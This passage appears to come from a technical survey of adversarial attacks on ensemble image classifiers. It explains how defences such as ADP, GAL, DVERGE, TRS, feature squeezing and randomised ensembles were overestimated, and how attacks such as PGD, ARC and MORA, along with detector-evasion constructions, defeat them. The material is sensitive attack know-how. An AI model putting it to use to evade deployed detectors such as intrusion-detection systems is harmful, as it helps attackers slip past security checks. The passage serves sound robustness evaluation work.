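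Another warning sign was that PGD sometimes did worse than the basic iterative method, even though the two differ only in their starting point. The step size could explain this. Ten steps of ε/10 can move a pixel value by at most ε in total, which is just enough to reach the edge of the budget from the original picture. If a random start puts the value halfway towards one edge, ten steps are not enough to reach the other.

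Tramèr and colleagues used the released code and trained weights and kept the budget at 0.01. They then strengthened the attack one change at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy of ADP |
|---|---|
| PGD as originally run, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per picture | 7% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack added, 20 steps | 5% |
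| Brendel-Bethge attack repeated on the remaining pictures | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference. The Brendel-Bethge attack instead starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Tramèr and colleagues generated these starting images using a 20-step PGD attack with a much larger budget of 0.15.

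Changing the step size alone removed 22 of the 48 points. This required no special loss, knowledge of the determinant or analysis of individual members, because the original attacks had not finished. Ten steps can be enough for an ordinary network, but the number has to be checked for each defence.

Later experiments with other ADP ensembles gave similar results. At the same budget, PGD with 50 steps left an accuracy of 9.3% in Yang and colleagues' tests and 9.0% in those of *TRS*. The difference from the original results was even larger for elastic-net attacks on MNIST, where Pang and colleagues had reported accuracies of 93.4% at c = 5 and 89.5% at c = 10, while *TRS* found 2.2% and 0.0%. Huang and colleagues also describe ADP as fairly vulnerable to strong attacks and add that its benefit shrinks quickly as the number of classes grows. Pang and colleagues' own figures show the same trend,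 with ADP raising accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, from 11.7% to only 18.3% under PGD at ε = 0.01.

There is some evidence that ADP also masks gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found nothing in its loss that would encourage this. But Yang and colleagues' eight-member ADP ensemble kept 4.9% accuracy under a white-box attack at ε = 0.02 and only 0.4% under attacks transferred from other models. Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception v3 was also more accurate under white-box attacks than under transferred ones.

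### Transfer robustness and white-box robustness

Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed only that GAL protects against black-box attackers, and they tested it against one. The attacker trained a separate five-member ensemble of the same architecture on the same data, made adversarial examples on it and tried them on the defended ensemble. For ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10, GAL raised accuracy under the momentum attack from 10.2% to 50.0% at ε = 0.03, but lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%. At ε = 0.09, GAL raised accuracy under the same attack only from 6.3% to 11.7%.

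Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack. They made 30 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 pictures, using undefended ensembles, and counted a picture as correct only if none of its 30 versions fooled the target. The white-box attacker ran PGD on the whole ensemble for 50 steps with five random starts. The table gives results for ensembles of three members, averaged over three training runs.

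| Training | No attack | Transferred examples, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 2.2% |

The DVERGE row is strong evidence that low transfer between members does not by itself protect an ensemble. At ε = 0.03, only 3 to 6% of the examples made for one member fooled another, but an attack on the whole ensemble at the same budget reduced its accuracy to 2.2%. Nearly every picture had a perturbation that defeated the members together, but attacks on single members rarely produced one.

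Yang and colleagues say that white-box robustness is not DVERGE's main purpose. They argue that many deployed systems keep their parameters private, so attackers have to rely on transfer. Against white-box attackers, they recommend adversarial training. An ensemble of three adversarially trained members kept 48.2% accuracy at ε = 0.03, though its clean accuracy was only 77.2%.

Even the black-box figures depend on what the attacker knows about the defence. When Yang and colleagues made the adversarial examples on ensembles trained with the same method as the target, GAL's accuracy at ε = 0.03 fell from 39.8% to 13.8% and DVERGE's from 51.0% to 23.8%. This attacker knows the training method but cannot see the target's weights. More than half of each defence's measured accuracy therefore depended on the attacker not knowing the training method.

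Adding members to DVERGE improved its robustness by roughly as much as the linear example suggests. White-box accuracy fell to about 10% at ε = 0.02 with three members and at ε = 0.03 with eight. This is a 1.5-fold increase in ε, compared with √(8/3) ≈ 1.63 for orthogonal gradients. The agreement may be partly luck, since these are L∞ budgets and the two ensembles were trained with different settings.

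The DVERGE tests had largely converged, unlike the original ADP tests. Raising the number of PGD steps from 50 to 1,000 lowered white-box accuracy at ε = 0.01 by at most 1.2 points. The DVERGE tests therefore avoided the mistake that accounted for most of ADP's apparent robustness, but a different kind of attack might still fool the ensemble more often.

*TRS* compared the methods under white-box attacks and included a version of its own method that penalised only gradient similarity. PGD took 50 steps.

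| Data set and attack | ADP | GAL | DVERGE | Gradient similarity only | TRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 71.7% | 35.7% | 95.8% | 66.2% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.1 | 4.5% | 4.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.15 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.8% | 0.0% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 58.8% | 19.2% | 63.8% | 56.1% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.01 | 9.0% | 8.3% | 37.1% | 0.0% | 50.5% |
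| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 15.1% |

The version that penalised only gradient similarity kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM on CIFAR-10 but fell to 0.0% against PGD, even at half the budget. Training had separated the gradients at the original images, where FGSM computes them, but an iterative attack could move to points where this separation no longer protected the ensemble. Adding the smoothness penalty raised accuracy from 0.0% to 50.5% at ε = 0.01. Smoothness also makes a single network harder to attack, so some of this gain may not come from diversity.

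TRS looks much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 15.1% at ε = 0.02, and the PGD comparison did not extend to the customary 8/255 (about 0.031). The elastic-net attack reduced its accuracy on MNIST to 23.3% at c = 5 and 1.4% at c = 10, but this attack has no distance limit and may have changed the images more than the L∞ attacks could. TRS's developers ran these tests, mostly with PGD and closely related attacks. An attack such as MORA, which changes the weight given to each member's gradient, might find adversarial examples that those attacks missed.

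Later methods also aim for diversity, but try to strengthen it or achieve it with less computation. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes one that adds adversarial training against a range of publicly available models, and another that saves time by training on faster but weaker attacks while encouraging diversity in the members' internal representations. Training on weak attacks can leave a single network defenceless against longer ones, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting, so the faster methods especially need testing with long iterative attacks on the whole ensemble.

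## Aiming an attack at the whole ensemble

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of every member of an ensemble, but must combine those gradients into a single perturbation. The best way to combine them depends on the aggregation rule, because the rule determines which combinations of member errors change the final answer. An attack built for the wrong rule can miss adversarial examples and so make the ensemble look more robust than it is.

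### An objective for each rule

| Aggregation rule | What the attacker needs | A suitable quantity to lower |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged logits | A wrong class leads in the average logits | Margin of the averaged logits |
| Averaged probabilities | A wrong class leads in the average probabilities | The correct class's average probability minus the highest other average |
| Majority vote | One wrong class gets more votes than the correct class | Median margin, for two classes and an odd number of members |
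| Unanimity | Every member gives the same wrong class | The largest gap between any member's top logit and its logit for the target class |
| Rejection by any detector | A wrong label and no alarm | The margin or the highest detector score, whichever is larger |
| Random choice of member | As many wrong members as possible, weighted by how often the system picks each | Expected accuracy |

Attackers often maximise the sum of the members' cross-entropy losses instead. This is easy to compute, but it can favour the wrong perturbation. Suppose that there are two classes and that two perturbations, A and B, leave three members with these probabilities for the correct class:

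| | A: 0.001, 0.9, 0.9 | B: 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Summed loss | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| Averaged logits | wrong | wrong |
| Averaged probabilities | right (0.60) | wrong (0.40) |
| Majority vote | right, 2 to 1 | wrong, 3 to 0 |

The summed loss is much higher for A, although B fools the ensemble under all three rules and A does so only under logit averaging. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the attack can keep increasing the summed loss through a member it has already fooled.

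The loss of the averaged probabilities avoids this problem. With p̄_y as the average probability of the correct class and L_i as member i's own cross-entropy, its gradient is

$$\nabla(-\log \bar p_y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\nabla L_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p_y^{(i)}}{\sum_j p_y^{(j)}} .$$

For perturbation A, the fooled member has a weight of less than 0.1% and the other two share the rest. The drawback is that the gradient of L_i is almost zero when member i is very confident in the correct class. Logits do not flatten in this way. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that attacks on several models at once work better on averaged logits than on averaged predictions or losses. Its own tests used normally trained models, so the finding may not apply to a voting defence.

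### Three margins and a vote

Suppose three members of a two-class ensemble have margins of 0.2, 0.3 and 5 on an image. The average margin is 1.83, and an attack on the mean must push it below zero. Under majority voting, the attacker needs only two members to be wrong, so pushing the margins of 0.2 and 0.3 below zero is enough.

If each margin depends on a different pixel and falls by 1 for each unit of change in that pixel's value, bringing the mean to zero takes an L2 change of 5.5/√3, or about 3.18. Turning the two weak votes takes only √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36. The attack on the mean also turns both votes, after a change of about 0.52. A tester who checks the vote after every step would notice this, but one who checks only whether the mean is negative would report about six times that distance.

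The attack on the mean can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose instead that all three margins depend on the same input value, and that raising it by 1 lowers each small margin by 1 but raises the large one by 5. The sum of the margins then rises by 3, so the attack lowers the value. The mean reaches zero when the value has fallen by 1.83, where the margins are 2.03, 2.13 and −4.17. The ensemble still votes 2 to 1 for the correct class, although raising the value by slightly more than 0.3 would have changed the result.

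### Gradients from one member or from all

*Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2018) compares attacks that use one member's gradient with attacks that average the loss gradients of all members. Each ensemble had ten small networks and averaged their probabilities. The members differed in their initial random weights, architecture, training images or the noise added to those images. The table shows accuracy for the ensembles whose members differed only in initial weights.

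| Data set and attack | Single network | Ensemble, one member's gradient | Ensemble, average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 37.9% | 61.0% | 45.2% |
| MNIST, basic iterative, ε = 0.2 | 9.1% | 65.2% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 17.8% | 45.4% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, basic iterative, ε = 0.02 | 11.9% | 52.3% | 68.3% |

Averaging the members' gradients strengthened FGSM, as one would expect, but weakened the iterative attack. This happened in all four kinds of ensemble on both data sets. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the gradients point towards different local maxima and block one another in later steps.

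The attack's settings would make this worse. Eight steps of ε/8 add up to exactly ε, so the attack could not change direction and still use the full perturbation allowed. The original tests of ADP had the same weakness. Averaging the loss gradients also gives the most influence to members that are already wrong, so the attack may have used many of its steps on them.

A white-box attacker can always use one member's gradient, so the accuracy under attack of the CIFAR-10 ensemble in the table is at most 52.3%, even if it is higher when the attack averages the gradients. Yet Strauss and colleagues used only the average gradient when they compared ensembles with other defences. In that comparison, an ensemble whose members trained on different random samples of the data kept 71.7% accuracy under the iterative attack on CIFAR-10, against 31.1% for adversarial training and 36.4% for defensive distillation.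 They had already reduced the same ensemble to 56.2% by using one member's gradient. The ensemble is still ahead at 56.2%, but eight attack steps are too few to settle the ranking.

### Tests that rely on transfer

Some evaluations do not use the ensemble's gradients. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) tested systems that detect intrusions in computer networks, where the attacker wants malicious traffic to pass as normal. Alatawi used eight attacks, including PGD and Carlini-Wagner, to make adversarial samples on one neural network, then tried them on fifteen detection models and three types of defence. An adversarially trained ensemble did best, cutting the attacks' average success rate from 0.41 to 0.03.

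Alatawi limits the claim to transferred attacks, which an ensemble can resist without resisting white-box attacks. DVERGE, for example, resisted about half of the transferred examples but almost no white-box attacks at the same budget. Even an attacker without access to the intrusion detector could make samples on several networks instead of one, or on a copy of the ensemble trained in the same way. An attacker who knew that the ensemble has a separate class for adversarial samples could steer samples away from both that class and the class for malicious traffic. The figure of 0.03 does not measure resistance to any of these attackers.

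Meng and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of their voting ensemble, ATHENA, but used only FGSM in that test. The ensemble's error rate was 10 to 20% lower than the undefended model's, except on the weakest perturbations, where it was no lower. Making an adversarial example took five times as long on average. Because FGSM takes only a single step, neither result gives much evidence about how the ensemble would withstand an iterative attack.

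### He and colleagues' attacks on three ensembles

Warren He and colleagues asked whether several weak defences could add up to a strong one. They adapted the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack to three ensembles by changing the part of its loss that measures misclassification. For each data set they drew 100 test images, discarded any that the classifier got wrong and attacked the rest. Generating each adversarial example took up to three minutes.

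#### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi's feature squeezing combines two ways of simplifying a picture. One reduces the number of brightness levels, which should remove small changes to many pixels. The other replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which should remove large changes to a few pixels. The detector runs the same classifier on the original picture and both simplified versions, and rejects the picture if the L1 distance between any two of the three sets of probabilities exceeds a threshold. For example, the distance between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) is 1.4. Xu and colleagues reported 99.74% detection accuracy on an equal mix of clean pictures and adversarial examples made with FGSM and JSMA, but they made those examples without taking the detector into account.

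He and colleagues first attacked the two parts separately. They included the median filter in the model they attacked, so the optimiser could take it into account. Rounding to fewer brightness levels removes the gradient, so they ran the optimiser on the network without rounding, then rounded the picture after each step and checked whether it still fooled the classifier. They repeated this from random starting points and kept the successful picture closest to the original.

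The median filter gave no protection. The average distance was 1.29 on MNIST, compared with 1.38 without a filter, and 0.205 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.214. Reducing the number of brightness levels helped. The distance rose to 3.86 with two levels on MNIST and to 0.945 with eight levels per colour on CIFAR-10.

To attack the complete detector, He and colleagues gave equal weight to the gradients from the original and median-filtered versions. They left the rounded version out of the gradient but included it when computing the detector's score, and kept only misclassified pictures that scored below Xu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3076. The attack succeeded on every picture. The average distance on MNIST was 4.76, 23% more than against the stronger part alone. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.601, less than the 0.945 against brightness-level reduction alone. The adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures had a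 lower average detector score than clean ones, 0.168 against 0.225.

The whole detector was defeated at a distance of about 0.6, while the rounding defence alone required 0.945. If a picture evades the whole detector, the classifier gives it similar probabilities before and after rounding, so it will usually misclassify the rounded version too. The same pictures should therefore defeat the rounding defence at about 0.6. The higher figure probably reflects an incomplete search, made harder by the missing gradient, and is weak evidence of how the combination compares with its parts.

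#### Specialists+1

Abbasi and Gagné's specialists+1 ensemble has one generalist, which can choose any class, and two specialists for each class. One specialist distinguishes among the classes that FGSM examples of that class are most often mistaken for, and the other covers the remaining classes. If the generalist and every specialist that can choose a class agree on it, the system averages their probabilities. Otherwise it averages all the members' probabilities, which lowers its confidence, and it can reject the picture as suspicious.

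For K classes, there are K pairs of specialists, and any target class t belongs to exactly one specialist in each pair. On MNIST, the attacker must therefore convince ten specialists and the generalist, or 11 of the 21 networks. He and colleagues added up the misclassification terms for those networks:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \sum_{j:\ t \in U_j} J\big(F_j(x'),\, t\big),$$

where U_j is the set of classes that network F_j can choose and J is the misclassification term. They picked the target classes at random and kept only pictures that the ensemble misclassified with a confidence above 0.999708, its average on clean pictures.

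The attack succeeded on every picture, at an average distance of 3.87. A high-confidence attack on a single classifier needed 3.65, only 6% less. The single classifier's confidence threshold was slightly lower, at 0.998951, so the ensemble's stricter threshold may account for part of the difference. The 33 pictures whose original class was often mistaken for the target class needed a distance of only 3.06, although the specialists were designed around those confusions. He et al. did not test the defence on CIFAR-10, because Abbasi and Gagné's networks had low accuracy there.

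#### Three detectors and an extra class

The third ensemble combined three independent detectors with one CIFAR-10 classifier. Gong and colleagues' detector is a separate network trained to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones. Metzen and colleagues' detector does the same with the outputs of the classifier's inner layers. Feinman and colleagues' detector estimates how typical the output of the last hidden layer is. The system rejects an image if any of the three detectors flags it.

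Let D_j(x) be detector j's score, which is positive when it raises an alarm, and let D(x) be the highest of the three. He and colleagues combined the classifier F and the detectors into a new classifier G with one extra class, "adversarial":

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} F(x)_i & \text{for } i \le N,\\[2pt] \big(D(x)+1\big)\,\max_j F(x)_j & \text{for } i = N+1, \end{cases}$$

where N is here the number of ordinary classes. If the highest logit is 8 and D(x) is 0.25, the extra class scores 10 and wins. If D(x) is −0.5, the extra class scores 4 and the original prediction stands. The construction relies on the highest logit being positive. The ordinary Carlini-Wagner loss then works on G without further changes, as long as the target is not the extra class. With all three detectors in place, the average distance rose from 0.11 to 0.18, an increase of about 60%.

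The full transfer rates between the three detectors show where their weaknesses overlap:

| Examples made against | Evade Gong | Evade Metzen | Evade Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman's detector adds little to Gong's and Metzen's, because more than 90% of the examples that evade either of those also evade it. Only about half of the examples that evade Gong's detector also evade Metzen's, and about half transfer the other way.

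#### How far the results reach

| Ensemble | Data set | One classifier, no defence | Strongest part | Whole ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 3.65 | not given | 3.87 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

He and colleagues conclude that combining weak defences does not automatically produce a strong one, and the detector result supports this well. The average distance rose by a substantial 60%, but only to 0.18, far below the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5. Their stronger claim, that an ensemble is not significantly more resilient than each of its components, has less support. They give no distances for the individual detectors, and on MNIST, feature squeezing made the required change more than three times as large as for the undefended classifier.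 They call a distance of 4.76 very small, but it equals changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.17, which is easy to see.

The small samples matter more for the distances than for the success rates. If an attack succeeds on all of 100 pictures, its true failure rate is probably no higher than about 3%. But the average distances come without any measure of spread, so the 6% difference for specialists+1 could be chance. The members of all three ensembles were also weak on their own, so the experiments do not show what happens when the members are already robust.

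### Attacks on a majority vote

Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, studied how to attack a vote among adversarially trained members. A vote, like a predicted class, has no useful gradient. They compared four ways around this, each of which works with existing attacks:

- **Summed logits.** The attacker replaces the vote with the sum of the members' logits and attacks that.
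- **Weakest member.** At each step, the attacker finds the members that are still right, picks the one with the lowest probability for the correct class and takes a small step against it. This continues until the vote changes or the steps run out.
- **Summed objectives.** The attacker adds up the members' Carlini-Wagner losses and lowers the total with PGD.
- **Every majority.** The attacker runs the summed-objective attack on each group of members just large enough to win the vote. Three members have only three pairs, but nine members have 126 groups of five.

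If the members' margins were 0.2, 0.3 and 5, the weakest-member attack would start with the member at 0.2, move to the one at 0.3 and never attack the third. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.03. One ensemble has three members trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The mixed ensemble has one member trained with TRADES, one with another variant called MART, and one with ordinary PGD training. FAB is a minimum-norm attack. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, from which Devvrit and colleagues kept only two improved versions of PGD.

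| Attack | Aimed at | Three TRADES members | Mixed members |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | summed logits | 57.2% | 63.2% |
| PGD | weakest member | 58.9% | 63.3% |
| FAB | summed logits | 70.1% | 77.1% |
| FAB | weakest member | 57.1% | 59.6% |
| AutoAttack | summed logits | 58.9% | 65.2% |
| AutoAttack | weakest member | 54.9% | 57.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | all three members | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | each pair of members | 58.3% | 60.6% |

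A tester who ran only FAB on the summed logits would have overestimated the mixed ensemble's robust accuracy by almost 20 points. With AutoAttack, switching from the summed logits to the weakest member lowered accuracy by 4.0 points when the members were alike and by 7.9 when they were mixed. This fits the example with conflicting margins, where the summed logits predict the vote poorly. With PGD, however, attacking the weakest member worked slightly worse than attacking the summed logits on both ensembles.

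The same mix of members was easier to fool when it actually summed their logits, with an accuracy of only 51.9%. On the same adversarial images, the TRADES member was right 65.5% of the time and the MART member 66.8%, but the PGD-trained member only 48.8%. Devvrit and colleagues concluded that the PGD-trained member's large logits had pulled the sum towards the wrong class.

### Randomly chosen members and the ARC attack

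A randomised ensemble picks one member for each prediction, choosing member i with probability α_i. The attacker does not know which member will answer, so the relevant measure is the expected accuracy,

$$A(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, \mathbf{1}\big[\,C_i(x+\delta) = y\,\big].$$

If an attack on a picture fools one of two equally likely members, the expected accuracy on that picture falls to 50%. The usual test runs PGD on the expected loss, the average of the members' losses weighted by α_i. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) proved that this attack can miss adversarial perturbations even when the members are linear.

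Suppose two equally likely members have margins of 1 − u and 1 − v, where u and v are changes to two input values, and the L2 budget is 1.2. The attacker can fool either member by spending the whole budget on one value, but fooling both would take a change of √2, or about 1.41. The expected loss is highest when the attacker splits the budget equally:

| Perturbation (u, v) | Margins | Summed cross-entropy | Expected accuracy |
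|---|---|---|---|
| (0.85, 0.85) | 0.15 and 0.15 | 1.24 | 100% |
| (1.2, 0) | −0.2 and 1 | 1.11 | 50% |

PGD starting from the original picture follows the diagonal and ends at the first of these points, where it fools neither member. More steps do not help, because the attack has already reached the maximum of its objective. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's proof, the two members have exactly opposite gradients, so the expected gradient is zero at the starting point and PGD never moves.

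Their alternative, ARC, works on the members one at a time and judges every move by the expected accuracy. In outline:

```
δ ← 0
repeat K times:
    step ← 0
    for each member, starting with the most probable:
        treat the member as linear and find its nearest class boundary
        candidate ← step, bent towards that boundary and rescaled to length η
        if the candidate does not raise expected accuracy:  step ← candidate
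    move δ by step and project it back into the budget,
        unless this raises expected accuracy
return δ
```

The algorithm bends the step just far enough to cross the new member's boundary, if it is within reach. In the example, ARC first moves to (1.2, 0) and fools member 1. Bending towards member 2 leads to about (0.23, 1.18), which fools member 2 but no longer fools member 1, so the expected accuracy stays at 50%, the lowest value possible within the budget. For linear members, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if every member initially classifies the input correctly and an adversarial perturbation exists, ARC finds one, though not necessarily the best one. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks.

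They used ARC on boosted adversarial training, a defence by Pinot and colleagues. It trains one model adversarially and a second on adversarial examples made against the first. It then chooses between them at random, picking the first about 90% of the time. The table gives accuracy under L∞ attacks, at 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other data sets.

| Data set | First model alone, PGD | Randomised pair, PGD on expected loss | Randomised pair, ARC |
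|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Under PGD the second model seemed to add 11 to 15 points, but under ARC the pair was less robust than the first model alone. The same happened with five network architectures on CIFAR-10, in both the L2 and L∞ norms. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the selection probabilities, accuracy under ARC was highest when the system never used the second model.

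The CIFAR-10 figure of 61.1% was implausible even without ARC. An attacker could ignore the second model and run PGD on the first, which would then be right 45.7% of the time. Even if the second model were right on every picture, the ensemble's expected accuracy would be no more than about 0.9 × 45.7% + 0.1 × 100%, or 51%. Restarting PGD from ten random points can normally only strengthen the attack, but here it raised the reported accuracy to 63.0%, because the extra runs found perturbations with a higher expected loss that fooled the members less often.

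Training for diversity made the error larger. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested an ensemble that chose one of three DVERGE members at random, with equal probability. Its accuracy was 43.4% under PGD on the expected loss but only 14.9% under ARC. Each member withstood about 87% of the examples made for the other members and none of those made for itself. Maximising the expected loss favours perturbations that do some damage to every member, but an attacker here gains more by completely defeating one or two.

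### MORA and reweighted members

Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, argue that even strong existing attacks considerably overestimate the robustness of ensemble defences, because averaging probabilities can hide the gradient when members are very confident, and because the gradients of members trained to have different ones partly cancel. Their MORA attack gives each member a weight and keeps adjusting these weights during the search.

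In each round, MORA first computes the outputs of the members and of the ensemble. It then rates how easy each member is to attack, using the gradient of the ensemble's output with respect to that member's output. It uses these ratings to weight the members' contributions to the loss and takes a PGD step along the resulting gradient. MORA also uses earlier techniques such as momentum, a schedule of step sizes and trying several target classes.

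MORA can attack ensembles that average logits, average probabilities or take a majority vote. For majority votes, it replaces each member's vote with a softmax at a temperature of 0.1. If two logits differ by 0.1, the vote splits 73% to 27%, while a difference of 1 makes it almost unanimous. This helps because most of the gradient comes from the members with small margins. With two classes and margins of 0.2, 0.3 and 5, about 70% of the softened vote's gradient comes from the first member, 30% from the second and almost none from the third. But if all three margins were 5, the softened vote would have almost no gradient. An attack therefore also needs information from the individual members, and MORA's loss uses their outputs as well as the ensemble's.

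Yu and colleagues tested defences including ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS under all three aggregation rules. Accuracy fell to 0% or close to it for most of them under L∞ perturbations of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, both well below the customary CIFAR-10 budget. MORA succeeded more often than the other attacks on every ensemble they tried, and often needed far fewer steps. When an ensemble averaged its logits, the attack could succeed even while most members still classified the input correctly. Yu and colleagues use this to question the assumption behind diversity training that an attacker must fool a majority of members.

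These results mainly concern ensembles that rely on low transfer between members instead of adversarial training. Devvrit and colleagues' vote among adversarially trained members kept 57.3% accuracy at a budget of 0.03, but they published that figure two years before MORA, so their test did not include it.

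## Diversified perturbations and how their results are combined

"Diversified perturbations" has no single fixed meaning. One evaluator may run the same attack from twenty starting points, while another runs four unrelated algorithms once each. Both hope that one search will find what another misses. An evaluator can vary five things:

| What varies | Failure it guards against | Why it matters for an ensemble |
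|---|---|---|
| Starting points | The search stops at a poor local maximum | Different starts can lead to different members' weaknesses |
| Losses and target classes | The gradient vanishes or points towards a class the attack cannot reach | Members may err towards different wrong classes, which leaves the combined answer right |
| Norms and budgets | The model resists only the perturbations in the test | Differences between members can help in one norm and not in another |
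| Source models | The target's own gradients mislead the attack | Examples made on one member may not fool the rest |
| Algorithms | The search method itself fails | Votes and detector thresholds have no useful gradient |

### Starting points

The simplest variation is to restart the attack from several random points. If one run finds an adversarial example for a vulnerable picture 30% of the time, ten independent runs all miss only 2.8% of the time. But the runs are independent only if they explore different regions. Tashiro, Song and Ermon found in *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (2020) that random changes to the pixels may barely change a network's logits, so many restarts begin from almost the same outputs.

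Their remedy, output-diversified initialisation, draws a random direction w with one number between −1 and 1 for each class. Before the attack starts, it takes a few steps that push the logits in that direction:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\, w^{\top} z(x_k))\big).$$

For the classes cat, dog and fox, w = (−0.9, 0.2, 0.7) lowers the cat logit and raises the fox logit, so the attack starts from an image that the network is closer to classifying as a fox. The next restart draws a new direction and may start closer to dog. Two steps per restart were enough in practice. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the logits of two starting points was 6.41 with this method and 0.38 with random pixel changes.

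With 20 restarts and the same amount of computation, the method lowered that network's accuracy under PGD from 46.06% to 44.45%. It also cut the average distance that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed on an ImageNet model from 1.58 to 1.32. The gains on MNIST were negligible. The main benefit is efficiency, since 20 restarts of 20 steps did slightly better on CIFAR-10 than an earlier, carefully tuned PGD attack with 180 restarts of 1,000 steps, which lowered accuracy to 44.51%.

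Tashiro and colleagues ran these tests on single networks. For an ensemble, an evaluator could draw w over the logits of all the members, so w would have 30 entries for three members and ten classes. Restarts would then differ in which member they weaken first.

Restarts help only if the tester keeps the perturbations that cause errors. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) uses one loss to choose the steps and the model's actual errors to choose which perturbation to keep. When Dbouk and Shanbhag tested a randomised ensemble using the same loss for both, extra restarts found perturbations with a higher expected loss that caused fewer errors.

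Restarts also leave less computing time for steps. Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the optimiser, loss and step size with a single run, then using the remaining computation for restarts. Cinà and colleagues found that too many restarts can weaken an attack when computation is limited. One library's version of APGD, which makes five random starts instead of the original's one, had an L1 score of about 26 on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.9 for the original.

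### Losses

As defensive distillation showed, cross-entropy fails when a model is extremely confident. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x(-\log p_y) = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i ,$$

so every coefficient approaches zero as p_y approaches one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. An attack on cross-entropy left its accuracy at 79.7%, barely below the 81.3% on clean pictures. A targeted attack with a different loss reduced it to 41.2%.

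That loss is a version of the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). With the logits in descending order as z_(1), z_(2), z_(3) and so on, the untargeted DLR is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

For logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 with the first class correct, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −1.0/1.9, or about −0.53. Rescaling the logits leaves the loss unchanged, and it becomes positive only when the classifier is wrong. It needs at least three classes, so it cannot be used to test a two-class detector.

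In Croce and Hein's comparison on individual models, the ordinary margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, but no loss is best everywhere. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) describe a weakness that all three losses share. Each contains several logits, and if one logit has a much larger gradient than the others, it alone determines the search direction. Averaging logits can create a similar imbalance between ensemble members, as it did in Devvrit and colleagues' tests when one member had large logits.

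Antoniou and colleagues switch between losses during a single PGD run. On all 25 models they tested, under L∞ budgets, this attack was stronger than PGD using any one of the losses throughout. They suggest that switching makes the search visit more distant points.

### Target classes

An untargeted attack usually moves toward the wrong class that is currently closest, even if the budget is too small to reach it. Suppose an attacker can change one input value by u, between −1 and 1. The correct class leads the first wrong class by 1 − 0.8u and the second by 1 + 1.5u. From any start above zero, an attack on the margin raises u to 1, where the correct class still leads by 0.2. From a start below zero, it lowers u to −1, where the second wrong class wins by 0.5. Using two random starts succeeds 75% of the time, whereas using two targeted runs, one for each wrong class, always succeeds.

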